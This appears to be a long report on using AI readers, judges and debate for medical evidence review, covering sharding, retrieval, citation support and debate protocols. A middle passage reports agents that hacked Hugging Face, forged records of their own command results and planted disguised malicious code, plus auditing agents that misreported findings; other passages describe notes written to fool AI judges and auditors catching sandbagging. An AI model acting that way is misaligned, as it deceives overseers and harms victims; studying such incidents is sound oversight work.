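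The medical test used expert risk-of-bias assessments from 187 reports of trials in children. Each assessment has 22 standard questions, which can be answered yes, no or no information. The researchers compared the judges on the 60 available trials where the experts had answered at least 16 of the questions.

| Judge | All questions in one call | Sharded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | 0.340 | 0.416 with one question per call |
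| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.470 | 0.435 to 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (strongest) | 0.405 | 0.372 to 0.422 |

Division helped only the weakest judge, and extra budget without division left that judge's score at 0.340. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that answering 22 questions at once overloads a weak model but not a strong one. Division may therefore stop helping with single trial reports as models improve. But a systematic review of 64 trials would need 1,408 answers, and giving them all at once could overload any current model.

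None of the judges agreed very closely with the experts. If the three answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.470 would mean agreement on about 65 percent of questions. Some of the disagreement may be about matters of opinion, since the strongest model agreed with the experts less than the middle one did.

Dividing the reading into smaller parts can give worse results. On the 116 criteria, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.860 with 32 criteria per call but 0.734 with one per call, which also used about 23 times as many input tokens. Splitting a single criterion into smaller checks usually made no difference or reduced accuracy, including on the clinical trials. A likely reason is that many of these judgments depend on the whole document. The human assessors cited a single supporting paragraph for only 13 percent of their risk-of-bias answers.

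Sharding can also make a judge harder to fool. The researchers had an AI system write eight notes, each arguing that a piece of work met every criterion, and kept the most effective one. On one submission, that note raised the share of unmet criteria that a single judge accepted from 8 to 30 percent, while the sharded judge accepted 4 percent. Sharding was less useful against notes that made a plausible case for each criterion. On the legal documents, such a note raised wrong acceptances from 33 to 51 percent. Sharding reduced this to 40 percent, and adding an opponent who argued against each criterion reduced it to 16 percent.

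So an opponent can be valuable even after the work has been divided, but it also has a drawback. When the attacker could revise the note over several rounds, judges who heard the opponent wrongly rejected 24 to 31 percent of the criteria that had been met.

### How errors add up

Sharding works only if a model can read all the evidence. When it can't, different readers have to take different parts of the text, and even very reliable readers will make mistakes somewhere. Suppose a model reads a patient's record in 200 parts and gets each part right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is

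0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13 percent. For a 90 percent chance that every part is right, each reading would have to be about 99.95 percent accurate.

How much this matters depends on how the judge combines the answers. On average, two of the 200 will be wrong. When the judge is counting how many of 200 trials favour a drug, being off by two rarely changes the conclusion. But if an argument has 200 steps that must all hold, one wrong answer is enough to make the judge reject a sound argument.

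A search for one fact falls between these cases. If a patient takes no blood thinners, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per part gives an 87 percent chance that the model will wrongly report one in at least one part. The judge can correct this by reading only the two or so passages the model flagged. But if the model misreads the part containing the only mention of a blood thinner, nothing will alert the judge to the mistake.

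If three readers each read every part and the majority decides, the chance that all 200 results are right rises from 13 to about 94 percent, again assuming independent errors. As with a vote among judges, the improvement is smaller if the readers make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do.

Combining the answers is another source of error. Reppert and colleagues cite 2022 research in which language models answered every subquestion correctly and still got the overall question wrong about 40 percent of the time. Newer models are surely better at this, but correct answers to the subquestions still don't guarantee a correct overall answer.

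### Facts that matter only together

Decomposition can fail even if nobody misreads anything, because a fact in one part may matter only in combination with a fact in another. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

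The same thing could happen to the 84-year-old woman with a suspected clot in her lung. Suppose one part of her record contains the D-dimer result of 700, and another contains heart clinic notes that mention a blood thinner. One reader correctly reports that the result is below her age-adjusted cut-off, while the other correctly reports that her heart condition is stable but leaves out the blood thinner, a routine prescription. That prescription could mean that the studies behind the cut-off don't apply to her, but the doctor wouldn't know this from the two summaries, which are both accurate.

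Checking every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical. With 200 parts there are 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Some patterns also involve many parts, such as a slow decline over ten visits that does not look important in any single note.

One remedy is to give each reader some context from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues showed the model its summaries of earlier parts of the book, but this doesn't help when an early detail becomes important only later, as in a mystery novel. Reppert and colleagues added context from earlier paragraphs in square brackets. Compared with the same method without brackets, accuracy rose from 55 to 65 percent for identifying experiments. It fell from 78 to 75 percent for identifying the groups and from 61 to 54 percent for how well patients followed the treatment, because the extra text added confusion.

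Splitting the question works better if someone already knows about the connection. A doctor who knows that blood thinners affect the D-dimer rule can have a reader search the whole record for them. For a record of median length, the simplest approach may be to let one model read everything and divide only the questions, as in sharding. That won't work for the whole medical literature, where someone first has to choose which documents to read.

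### METR's reading of 1,300 transcripts

In a recent investigation outside medicine, people had to delegate almost all of the reading. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days examining the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Semafor puts the total length at roughly that of 10,000 typical novels.

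The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. They ran twelve sweeps, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. In each sweep, the model went through every transcript one context window at a time, listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An AI analysis agent, often directing sub-agents, then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, and wrote a report. The investigators read the reports and some of the original passages.

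They could check some of this work well because there was a definite right answer to look for. To find out whether important transcripts were missing, they picked 100 random messages between the hacking agents and asked an analysis agent to find the sender of each. It found the exact action that sent 93 of them and identified a likely sender for six more. They also compared 20 of their estimated times with exact times from OpenAI.

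The analysis agents' accounts of the hacking agents' behaviour were much harder to check. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious, and a second agent asked to review the case suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

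The results also depended on what each sweep was designed to find. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had forged the recorded results of their own commands. The investigators discovered examples in follow-up work and added a sweep for transcript tampering, which led them to at least 96 cases. They might never have run that sweep if they hadn't noticed the first examples.

METR concludes that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that no person could have read so much in six days. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, since copies of it had taken part in the hack.

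In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested this kind of reading on transcripts that people had labelled. With the AI auditors set to flag 5 percent of innocent transcripts by mistake, the best ones caught nearly all cases where an agent had cheated on a task and about 80 percent of cases where an agent had hidden its abilities.

Suppose 20 of 1,300 transcripts contain hidden abilities. At those rates, an auditor would flag 16 of them, along with 64 that contain none. People would have to read only 80 transcripts, but they would miss the other four with hidden abilities. Hall and Thompson therefore consider AI auditors very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not good enough for tasks that require catching nearly every case. If medical reading is similar, AI readers will be more dependable for estimating what share of trials favour a drug than for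 confirming that a patient's record never mentions a blood thinner.

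## Finding and quoting the evidence

AI models can divide up a patient's record and read all of it, but having them read all 40 million entries in PubMed for one patient would be very wasteful. A person, or more often a program, first has to choose which documents are worth reading. Mistakes in this retrieval step are harder to notice than mistakes in reading, because a judge who doubts a summary can check it against the study, but nothing the judge sees will show that the search missed a study.

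### From PubMed to the judge

Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, describe a system they built for a contest in answering biomedical questions from PubMed. It works roughly like this:

1. The system takes the question as its query. Optionally, a language model also writes a hypothetical answer to search with, because relevant papers tend to resemble an answer more than a question.
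2. A keyword search returns the 100 best matches, and a second search, which compares meanings instead of words, returns another 100.
3. The system merges the two lists, and models trained for the purpose compare each document with the question and rank the documents again.
4. A language model picks out the most relevant passages from the titles and abstracts at the top of the list.
5. Other models write an answer from those documents and passages.

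Before a judge can rely on a quotation, software has to confirm that it appears in its source, and a person or a model has to decide whether it supports the claim. The software check matters even here, because the model in step 4 writes the passages out itself and could change a word.

At most 200 documents get past step 2, and any debate about the answer could use only those. The hypothetical answer in step 1 is also a risk. If the model wrongly guesses that a D-dimer cut-off is unsafe, the search may favour papers that reach the same conclusion.

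Two measures describe how well a search works:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

precision = relevant documents found / all documents found

Recall is the same quantity as the sensitivity of a medical test. Schouten and colleagues' D-dimer search yielded five usable papers out of 2,696, a precision of about 0.2 percent. Reviewers accept such low precision because a broader search usually has higher recall. Nobody can calculate the recall of that search, however, because there is no complete list of the relevant studies. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports on a tool with 88 percent precision but only 40 percent recall. It missed six in ten relevant items, but a judge who looked only at its results would think it was excellent.

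The evidence that reaches a judge can be faulty in three ways. The AI system may cite a source that doesn't exist, cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, or leave out a relevant source. The judge can detect an invented source by looking it up and an unsupported claim by reading the cited passage, but detecting an omission takes another search.

Developers began training models to cite sources so that people could judge their answers. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and cited the pages it used. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) quoted the passage meant to support its answer. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, worked on GopherCite. Both systems made it easier to check the evidence a model cited, but neither helped people find evidence it had left out.

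### Real quotations that don't support the claim

Language models seem to invent sources less often than they used to. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, cite a 2025 evaluation in which at most 52 percent of the references that models generated matched a real article. In their own tests of newer research tools, every article named in the five scored searches exists. A sixth tool, whose search they excluded for breaking the rules, listed an article that doesn't exist.

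Unsupported claims are still common. SourceCheckup (2025) tested whether the sources models cite in medical answers support the claims in those answers. According to a summary by Al Kalbani and colleagues, 50 to 90 percent of the responses from seven models were not fully supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. Those models are old, but three studies from 2026 find similar gaps.

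| Study | Material | Quotation exists in the source | Source or quotation supports the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?* | Google's AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions | Not tested | 56.7% of cited statements |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction* | 14 models answering 222 questions from four clinical guidelines | 36.3 to 100% of claims | 13.2 to 78.3% of claims |
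| Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work* | Three models classifying 200 cancer trials from their abstracts | 83.3 to 91.2% of runs | 48.0 to 78.8% of answers with evidence |

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Agnoli and colleagues collected them in September 2026 and used a model to check each statement against the cited pages. The 56.7 percent is an estimate that corrects for the model's mistakes. Another 20.8 percent of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One Overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice. Of the Overviews on high-risk questions, 17.6 percent cited nothing, compared with 6.4 percent on low-risk questions.

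Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relation between how accurate an Overview was and how well its sources supported it. So good citations don't show that the whole answer is right. A model can accurately repeat a poor web page, or state something true that its source doesn't mention.

Zhang and colleagues required each claim to come with a word-for-word quotation, not just a link, and the quotation had to be enough to verify the claim on the spot. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. Most of the others had partial support. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", and the quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the starting time.

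This is partly a problem of choosing what to quote. A second model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found the missing support for most of these claims, which raised the supported share to 85.1 percent. The test was easier than real clinical work because the researchers generated every question from a guideline section that contained the answer.

A quotation can fully support a claim and still mislead. If a debater quoted the D-dimer test's specificity accurately but applied it to the wrong cut-off, checking that the quoted words appear in the source and support the claim would not catch the mistake unless the claim named the cut-off.

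### Studies that the search misses

Researchers can count what a search missed only if they already know everything it should have found. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore used a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe. The reviewers had compiled 102 articles that mention the term. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave five AI research tools the same instructions to find those articles. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57.

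Much of the shortfall came from limited access. With a university library login, one tool went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79. Without the login, some articles were unavailable because they required subscriptions, and one publisher's website blocked automated requests. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, so a phrase search can't match their text. In medicine, PubMed offers free abstracts, but details that appear only in the full text of a subscription journal pose the same access problem.

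Automated systematic reviews run into these obstacles too. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) reports a test of its system against a human meta-analysis of seven studies. The system included five of the seven. Its search missed one, and it could not retrieve the full text of the other. It also added three studies, one too recent for the human reviewers to have found and one irrelevant. *MetaSyn* (2026) reports that, on a larger set of tests, a system based on keyword search recovered 45.4 percent of the studies that belonged in the reviews.

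The most impressive results come from otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen articles, extract their data and assess their risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level human researchers:

| Task | Test material | otto-SR | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping relevant articles (sensitivity) | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
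| Rejecting irrelevant articles (specificity) | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The developers then had otto-SR reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It identified 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews included 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the reviews. After people checked the system's output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significance.

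The low human score is unsurprising. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports that error rate from a randomised trial, and such errors are why careful reviews use two screeners. If otto-SR's results hold up elsewhere, it would miss fewer relevant studies than a typical person at this step.

But its 96.7 percent applies only to screening. A study absent from the initial 32,357 records can't count as a miss, so the figure doesn't measure how well the search worked. Even with high specificity, a lot of work remains when relevant studies are rare. If the system wrongly kept 2.1 percent of 146,276 records, someone would have to remove about 3,000 irrelevant ones to get to the 114.

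The time saved is still large. In a conference abstract of the same title, Cao (2026) puts the work on the 12 reviews at two days instead of about 12 work-years. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that this assumes one work-year per review. At the average of 881 person-hours given earlier, 12 reviews would take about five work-years, which hardly weakens the case for automation.

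A judge who can't repeat the screening can still inspect some of its decisions if the system records them. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, unlike ordinary AI research tools, gives a reason for every exclusion and a source for every extracted value. An opponent could then challenge a particular exclusion, and the judge would need to read only the excluded study.

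### What an opponent adds to the search

Suppose 40 studies are relevant to a diagnosis and each debater misses a tenth of them, or 4. If the debaters miss studies independently, the chance that both miss a given study is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, so together they miss only 0.4 studies on average.

Now suppose the debaters use the same search engine, and 3 of the 40 studies aren't in its index, so neither debater can find them. If each also misses one of the other 37 at random, about 3.03 studies on average are still missing after both searches, and the second search has achieved very little.

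The weather articles suggest that overlap of this kind is substantial. Judging by their individual results, the five tools would together have found about 78 of the 102 articles if they had missed articles independently, but they found only 57. One tool reported a further 19 articles without naming them, so the true overlap may be smaller. The obvious remedy is to give debaters different places to search. Frandsen, Moos and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary databases increased literature search coverage beyond PubMed and Embase*, warn that reviewers who rely on only a few databases can miss relevant studies, and two debaters who search the same few databases must run the same risk.

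In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave two debaters different search tools for fact-checking questions. One searched a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searched the live web. After each round, each debater could write a new query in response to the other's argument. Accuracy was up to 5.5 percent higher than in a debate system whose documents stayed fixed from the start. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of different tools from the benefit of searching again.

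Jeong and colleagues' debaters were trying to agree, and this matters because the figure of 0.4 missed studies assumes that each debater shows the judge everything it finds. A debater trying only to win has no reason to do that. Suppose 20 of the 40 studies favour each side, and each debater finds 18 of the studies that help it and shows only those. The judge sees 36 studies and misses 4, as many as with one honest searcher. Even if a debater finds the 2 studies that its opponent missed, it does not show them.

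The opponent is still very useful, because a single adviser with the same motive would show the judge only 18 of the 40. But the opponent mostly corrects concealment, and failures to find evidence remain. The judge would get the full benefit of two searches only if the rules made both debaters hand over everything relevant they found. This would be hard to enforce with human lawyers, but software can log every document an AI debater opens.

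### The economics of selective disclosure

Economists studied this kind of concealment long before anyone proposed AI debate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a decision maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, much like a debater limited to verified quotations.

A sufficiently sceptical judge can sometimes get the truth from a single adviser with a stake in the answer. Suppose the judge knows that an adviser who favours a drug has the results of ten trials. If the adviser shows only six results, all favourable, the judge assumes that the other four are unfavourable. An adviser with a seventh favourable result therefore has good reason to show it, and the judge gets the right count. This reasoning fails if the judge doesn't know how many trials there are, or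 can't be sure that the adviser has seen them. Both are normal when the evidence is a medical literature.

Milgrom and Roberts also show that competition can protect an unsceptical judge, who takes the facts shown at face value. It works if, whenever the judge is heading for a decision that full information would change, at least one party prefers the fully informed decision and so has a reason to reveal more. Debaters with opposite answers meet this condition, since one of them always gains from the right verdict. But the result also assumes that the parties have all the facts and that the judge can take in whatever they reveal.

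Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, drop the assumption that the judge can take in everything. In their example, five facts are each equally likely to favour either side, and the side favoured by at least three deserves to win. Both debaters know all five facts, but they can raise only two in total. The problem is to find the rule that gives the wrong verdict in as few as possible of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

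If only one debater speaks, the best rule fails in 4 of the 32 cases. The judge divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and the speaker wins by showing two favourable facts from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has two in one group, so a deserving speaker never loses. The rule fails when the speaker has only two favourable facts and both are in the same group.

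If one debater raises a fact and the other replies with one, the best rule fails in only 3 cases. The rule has to specify which replies count:

| Fact raised by the first debater | Replies that defeat it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first debater raises fact 1 and the opponent answers with fact 3. Each side has shown one fact, but the judge should rule for the first debater, because the opponent would have used fact 2 if it had supported their side. Fact 2 must therefore also favour the first debater. Similarly, if one side in a medical debate cites a trial in patients over 80 and the other answers with a trial in patients under 50, the judge has some reason to suspect that no better answer exists.

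The improvement is modest, from 12.5 percent wrong verdicts to 9.4 percent. The example is very simple, and it assumes that a debater who doesn't mention a fact doesn't have it. With a large literature, the opponent may not have found the right trial, and then the judge will treat a weak reply as stronger evidence than it is.

### How model judges use the evidence they get

In many systems, the judge that receives the selected passages is another model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much such judges depend on the text they are given. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported, three judges given only the claim scored between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. They scored between 0.775 and 0.795 when also given the source document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the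 source it scored far lower than the cheapest did with it.

The judges didn't need the whole source to find most of the errors. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text. The judge found 90.8 percent of the errors that people had marked, compared with 92.7 percent with the full source. It also made slightly more false complaints (3.73 per error-free answer, up from 3.36), enough to miss the target the researchers had set in advance.

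This is encouraging for retrieval, but the conditions were undemanding. The full source was already a small set of passages, and a program chose the sentences that most closely matched the claim. A debater trying to win would choose differently. The closest matches also aren't always the sentences that matter. For a claim that an elderly patient's D-dimer result is below her cut-off, they would probably not include a mention of blood thinners.

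Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the right source with an unrelated one did much more harm. There were 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with an unrelated one.

The most surprising result was that when a judge of news summaries had the original article, adding a correct summary written by a person lowered the judge's score from 0.769 to 0.618. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge compared the two summaries and objected to anything the human one had left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. A model judge that gets a review's abstract together with the underlying trials might likewise reject a true claim because the abstract doesn't mention it.

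In these tests, the source usually supported one answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges saw the evidence for and against each claim and could answer that it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Four recent models still answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 21.3 to 48.0 percent of cases, and a panel of three older models did so in 18.7 percent. For example, the panel rejected, with an average confidence of 0.96, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (low oxygen), although the evidence included an exception for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

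These mistakes should have been rare, because the instructions told the judges not to reduce a conflict to one side and included three worked examples. With neutral instructions, the four models chose a side on about 59 to 64 percent of the claims.

Xu later gave the judges the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether it contained material on both sides. This check proved reliable for two of the models. For about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong, those two answered yes and quoted from each side. So they could identify the conflict, though this doesn't prove that they took it into account when they gave their verdicts.

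Voting hid some of the disagreement. In about half of the panel's mistakes, one judge had declined to choose a side and the other two outvoted it. Letting any single judge block a one-sided verdict by reporting a conflict cut the mistakes from 18.7 to 10.0 percent, but reduced accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78 to 67 percent. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu planned to have people check independently but did not.

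More searching can't prevent this kind of mistake, because no evidence was missing. Debate could make it worse, because the usual format requires the judge to pick a winner. When Xu removed the option of reporting a conflict, judges chose a side on at least 84 percent of the conflicting claims. So a medical debate should probably let the judge rule that the evidence is mixed.

### Faults in the collection itself

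A search can only find what is in the collection, and many clinical trials never appear in a journal. Unpublished trials tend to have less favourable results than published ones. Suppose researchers run 60 trials of a drug and half have favourable results, but journals publish 27 of the favourable trials and only 13 of the others. Two debaters who find and disclose every published trial will show the judge 27 favourable results out of 40, or about two thirds. The judge will then overestimate the drug, even though every quotation is genuine.

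Trial registries help somewhat, because researchers are supposed to register a trial before they know its result. A debater can use a registry to show that, say, 20 of 60 trials never reported results. The judge then has reason to be sceptical in the way Milgrom and Roberts describe, though a trial may go unreported for reasons unrelated to its result, such as a lack of funding.

Retracted studies are easier to deal with. A quotation check will pass a sentence from a retracted paper as long as the paper still contains those words, so the system needs a separate check for retractions. Cochrane's guidance on searching includes a section on identifying fraudulent and retracted studies. In a debate, the opponent also has a strong incentive to look for retractions, because a single notice can be enough to rule out a study.

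Undiscovered fraud is much harder to handle, and so is an honest error that other researchers have repeated. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' study, one AI-written synthesis described the Spanish plume as a layer of warm, moist air. Several of the articles describe it that way, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A debater could support the wrong description with accurate quotations from those articles.

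*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether the source is adequate for the decision at hand, given its design, date and patients. Software can check the first far more easily than the second. Even an expert who reads the whole report of a fabricated trial may find nothing wrong, because the evidence of fraud may be in patient data that the researchers never released.

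## When no single piece of evidence settles the question

Debate works best when one fact can settle the dispute, such as the colour of a pixel or the result of trial 48. Many medical conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose ten small studies each suggest that a drug works, and each result is 1.5 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. A judge who starts at even odds and treats the studies as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and gets about 58 to 1, a probability of 98.3 percent. If Bob proves that one study is worthless, he has found a real flaw, but the probability only falls to 97.5 percent.

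Under the original rules, a debater who exposes a single flaw wins, so Alice would lose this debate even though she is probably right. But telling judges to overlook single flaws could let a debater win by slightly exaggerating many pieces of evidence. If each result is only 1.1 times as likely when the drug works as when it doesn't, the ten studies justify 72 percent confidence that it works, not 98 percent. Alice has then exaggerated all ten, but Bob can dispute only one at a time, and none of the exaggerations looks important by itself.

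One remedy, from the original 2018 proposal, is for the debaters to state a confidence for each point. Alice might say the first study alone justifies a probability of 60 percent, while Bob says 52 percent. The judge can then see how much weight each gives the study, and software can combine the figures.

The rules also have to reward debaters for giving accurate probabilities. The obvious rule, which gives the win to whoever was closer to the truth, doesn't do this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that has a 98 percent chance of being true. If the honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. They therefore switched to a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating the true probability. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 points more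 than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater would gain about 2 points and lose about 10.6.

Stated confidences still leave two problems. Ten studies that all relied on the same faulty blood test provide little more evidence than one, so multiplying their odds would be a mistake. And a judge who reads a single study can't easily tell whether 60 or 52 percent is the better figure.

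### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges on physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters kept finding loopholes, so the researchers kept changing the rules. To deal with evasive answers, they required a fixed format of claims and objections. Because true claims can be misleading together, they let debaters dispute whether an opponent's claims supported the answer. They also added cross-examination, which stopped debaters from changing what their words meant.

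They found no fix for what they named the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long that both sides knew it was wrong but neither knew where. The recipe is simple:

1. Start with the answer to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would support the answer if the judge accepted it.
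4. Defend the claim in the same way, with further claims.

The debater doesn't need to know which of these claims are false.

Bob can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, but no publicly known method can factor a number this large in a practical amount of time. Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the process and find the factors, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the disputed range again.

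Bob can present his own argument, a proof that the fast test works. Alice can then copy his complaint and say that his proof has a mistake somewhere, though she can't say where. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, but so will almost every step the judge checks in Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could probably convince the judge that his proof is much easier to check than a search for factors. They saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates, where the honest ones were long too. Two had already reached around 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. The largest disagreement over a single claim at the end of a branch was about 100 percent against 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, which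 Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

The same could happen in medicine. Suppose Alice argues that a drug prevents deaths, in 100 steps that run from its chemistry to its effect on the heart. Bob has a large trial in which patients who took the drug died more often. He has good reason to think she is wrong, but the trial doesn't show which step is faulty. If exactly one step is faulty and he challenges one at random, he has a 1 percent chance of finding it. He would need to check 95 of the 100 steps to have a 95 percent chance.

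### Small or robust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. This is possible if the argument is small enough to check nearly all of it, or if it is robust, meaning that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. For example, if an argument has 100 steps and fails only when at least 20 are wrong, ten random checks will find a mistake in a failed argument about 90 percent of the time.

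They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust. The theorems that extended debate to PSPACE and NEXP assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They say that with realistic debaters, debate covers only MA, the class of questions for which a fast judge can check a written proof using random choices.

Part of the difficulty is that experts often know more than they can prove. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Much of their confidence comes from having seen many cases. In a study by Kline and colleagues, emergency doctors sorted patients by risk quite well without a formula. A doctor who had to defend such an estimate in a debate would need to construct an argument afterwards, and it might not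 resemble how the doctor reached the estimate.

### Writing out the whole argument

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the debaters must finish in a reasonable amount of time and the judge in much less. The honest debater can always win under these limits because, as in cross-examination, Alice must first write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge.

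This rules out the trick with RSA-2048, where Alice summarises a huge search in one sentence and leaves Bob to look for the error. To show that the number has no factors, she would now have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

The drawback is that honest debaters have to write everything out too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to a programmer who must document why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If each claim depends on ten others and the argument has six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. The judge may need to look at only one of them, but somebody has to write and check them all. That is manageable for scoring 64 trials, but much less realistic for everything a specialist takes for granted when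 making a diagnosis.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025, lets the debaters explore only part of the argument again. It avoids obfuscation by changing what Bob has to do. He no longer needs to find a false claim, only to give sensible probabilities, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. A simplified version goes like this:

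1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. Alice splits that sub-claim, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. Software works out what these imply for the sub-claim and compares the result with his earlier figure. Alice gains points if the figure has moved in the direction she predicted and loses points if it has moved the other way.
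6. In the last round, a person judges the sub-claim, and the verdict replaces Bob's new figure in the comparison.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says one step is false and gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says his figure is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01 points (1 − 0.99), and if it is false, she loses 0.99. Since 99 of the 100 steps are true, her gains and losses average out to zero. If Bob had to find the false step instead, Alice would win 99 times out of 100.

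Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining much by lying and needs only somewhat more computing power than hers. The proof doesn't give developers a way to build Bob's strategy, because constructing it requires knowing the true answers. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

How much more computation Bob needs also depends heavily on how many sub-claims Alice uses at once. With q sub-claims, the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor q × 2³ᑫ, which is 1,536 for three sub-claims and about 10 billion for ten. The factor would be impractically large for a list of 64 trials, so Alice would have to divide them into small groups first. This is only an upper bound, and a trained system might need less computation.

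### What stability means

Bob's probabilities can also defeat a correct argument. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Alice knows it, but Bob again says that exactly one is false. Although he is completely wrong about the conclusion, his figure of 99 percent for each step is off by only one point. Whichever step Alice picks, she gains only 0.01, which is too little to distinguish her reliably from a liar.

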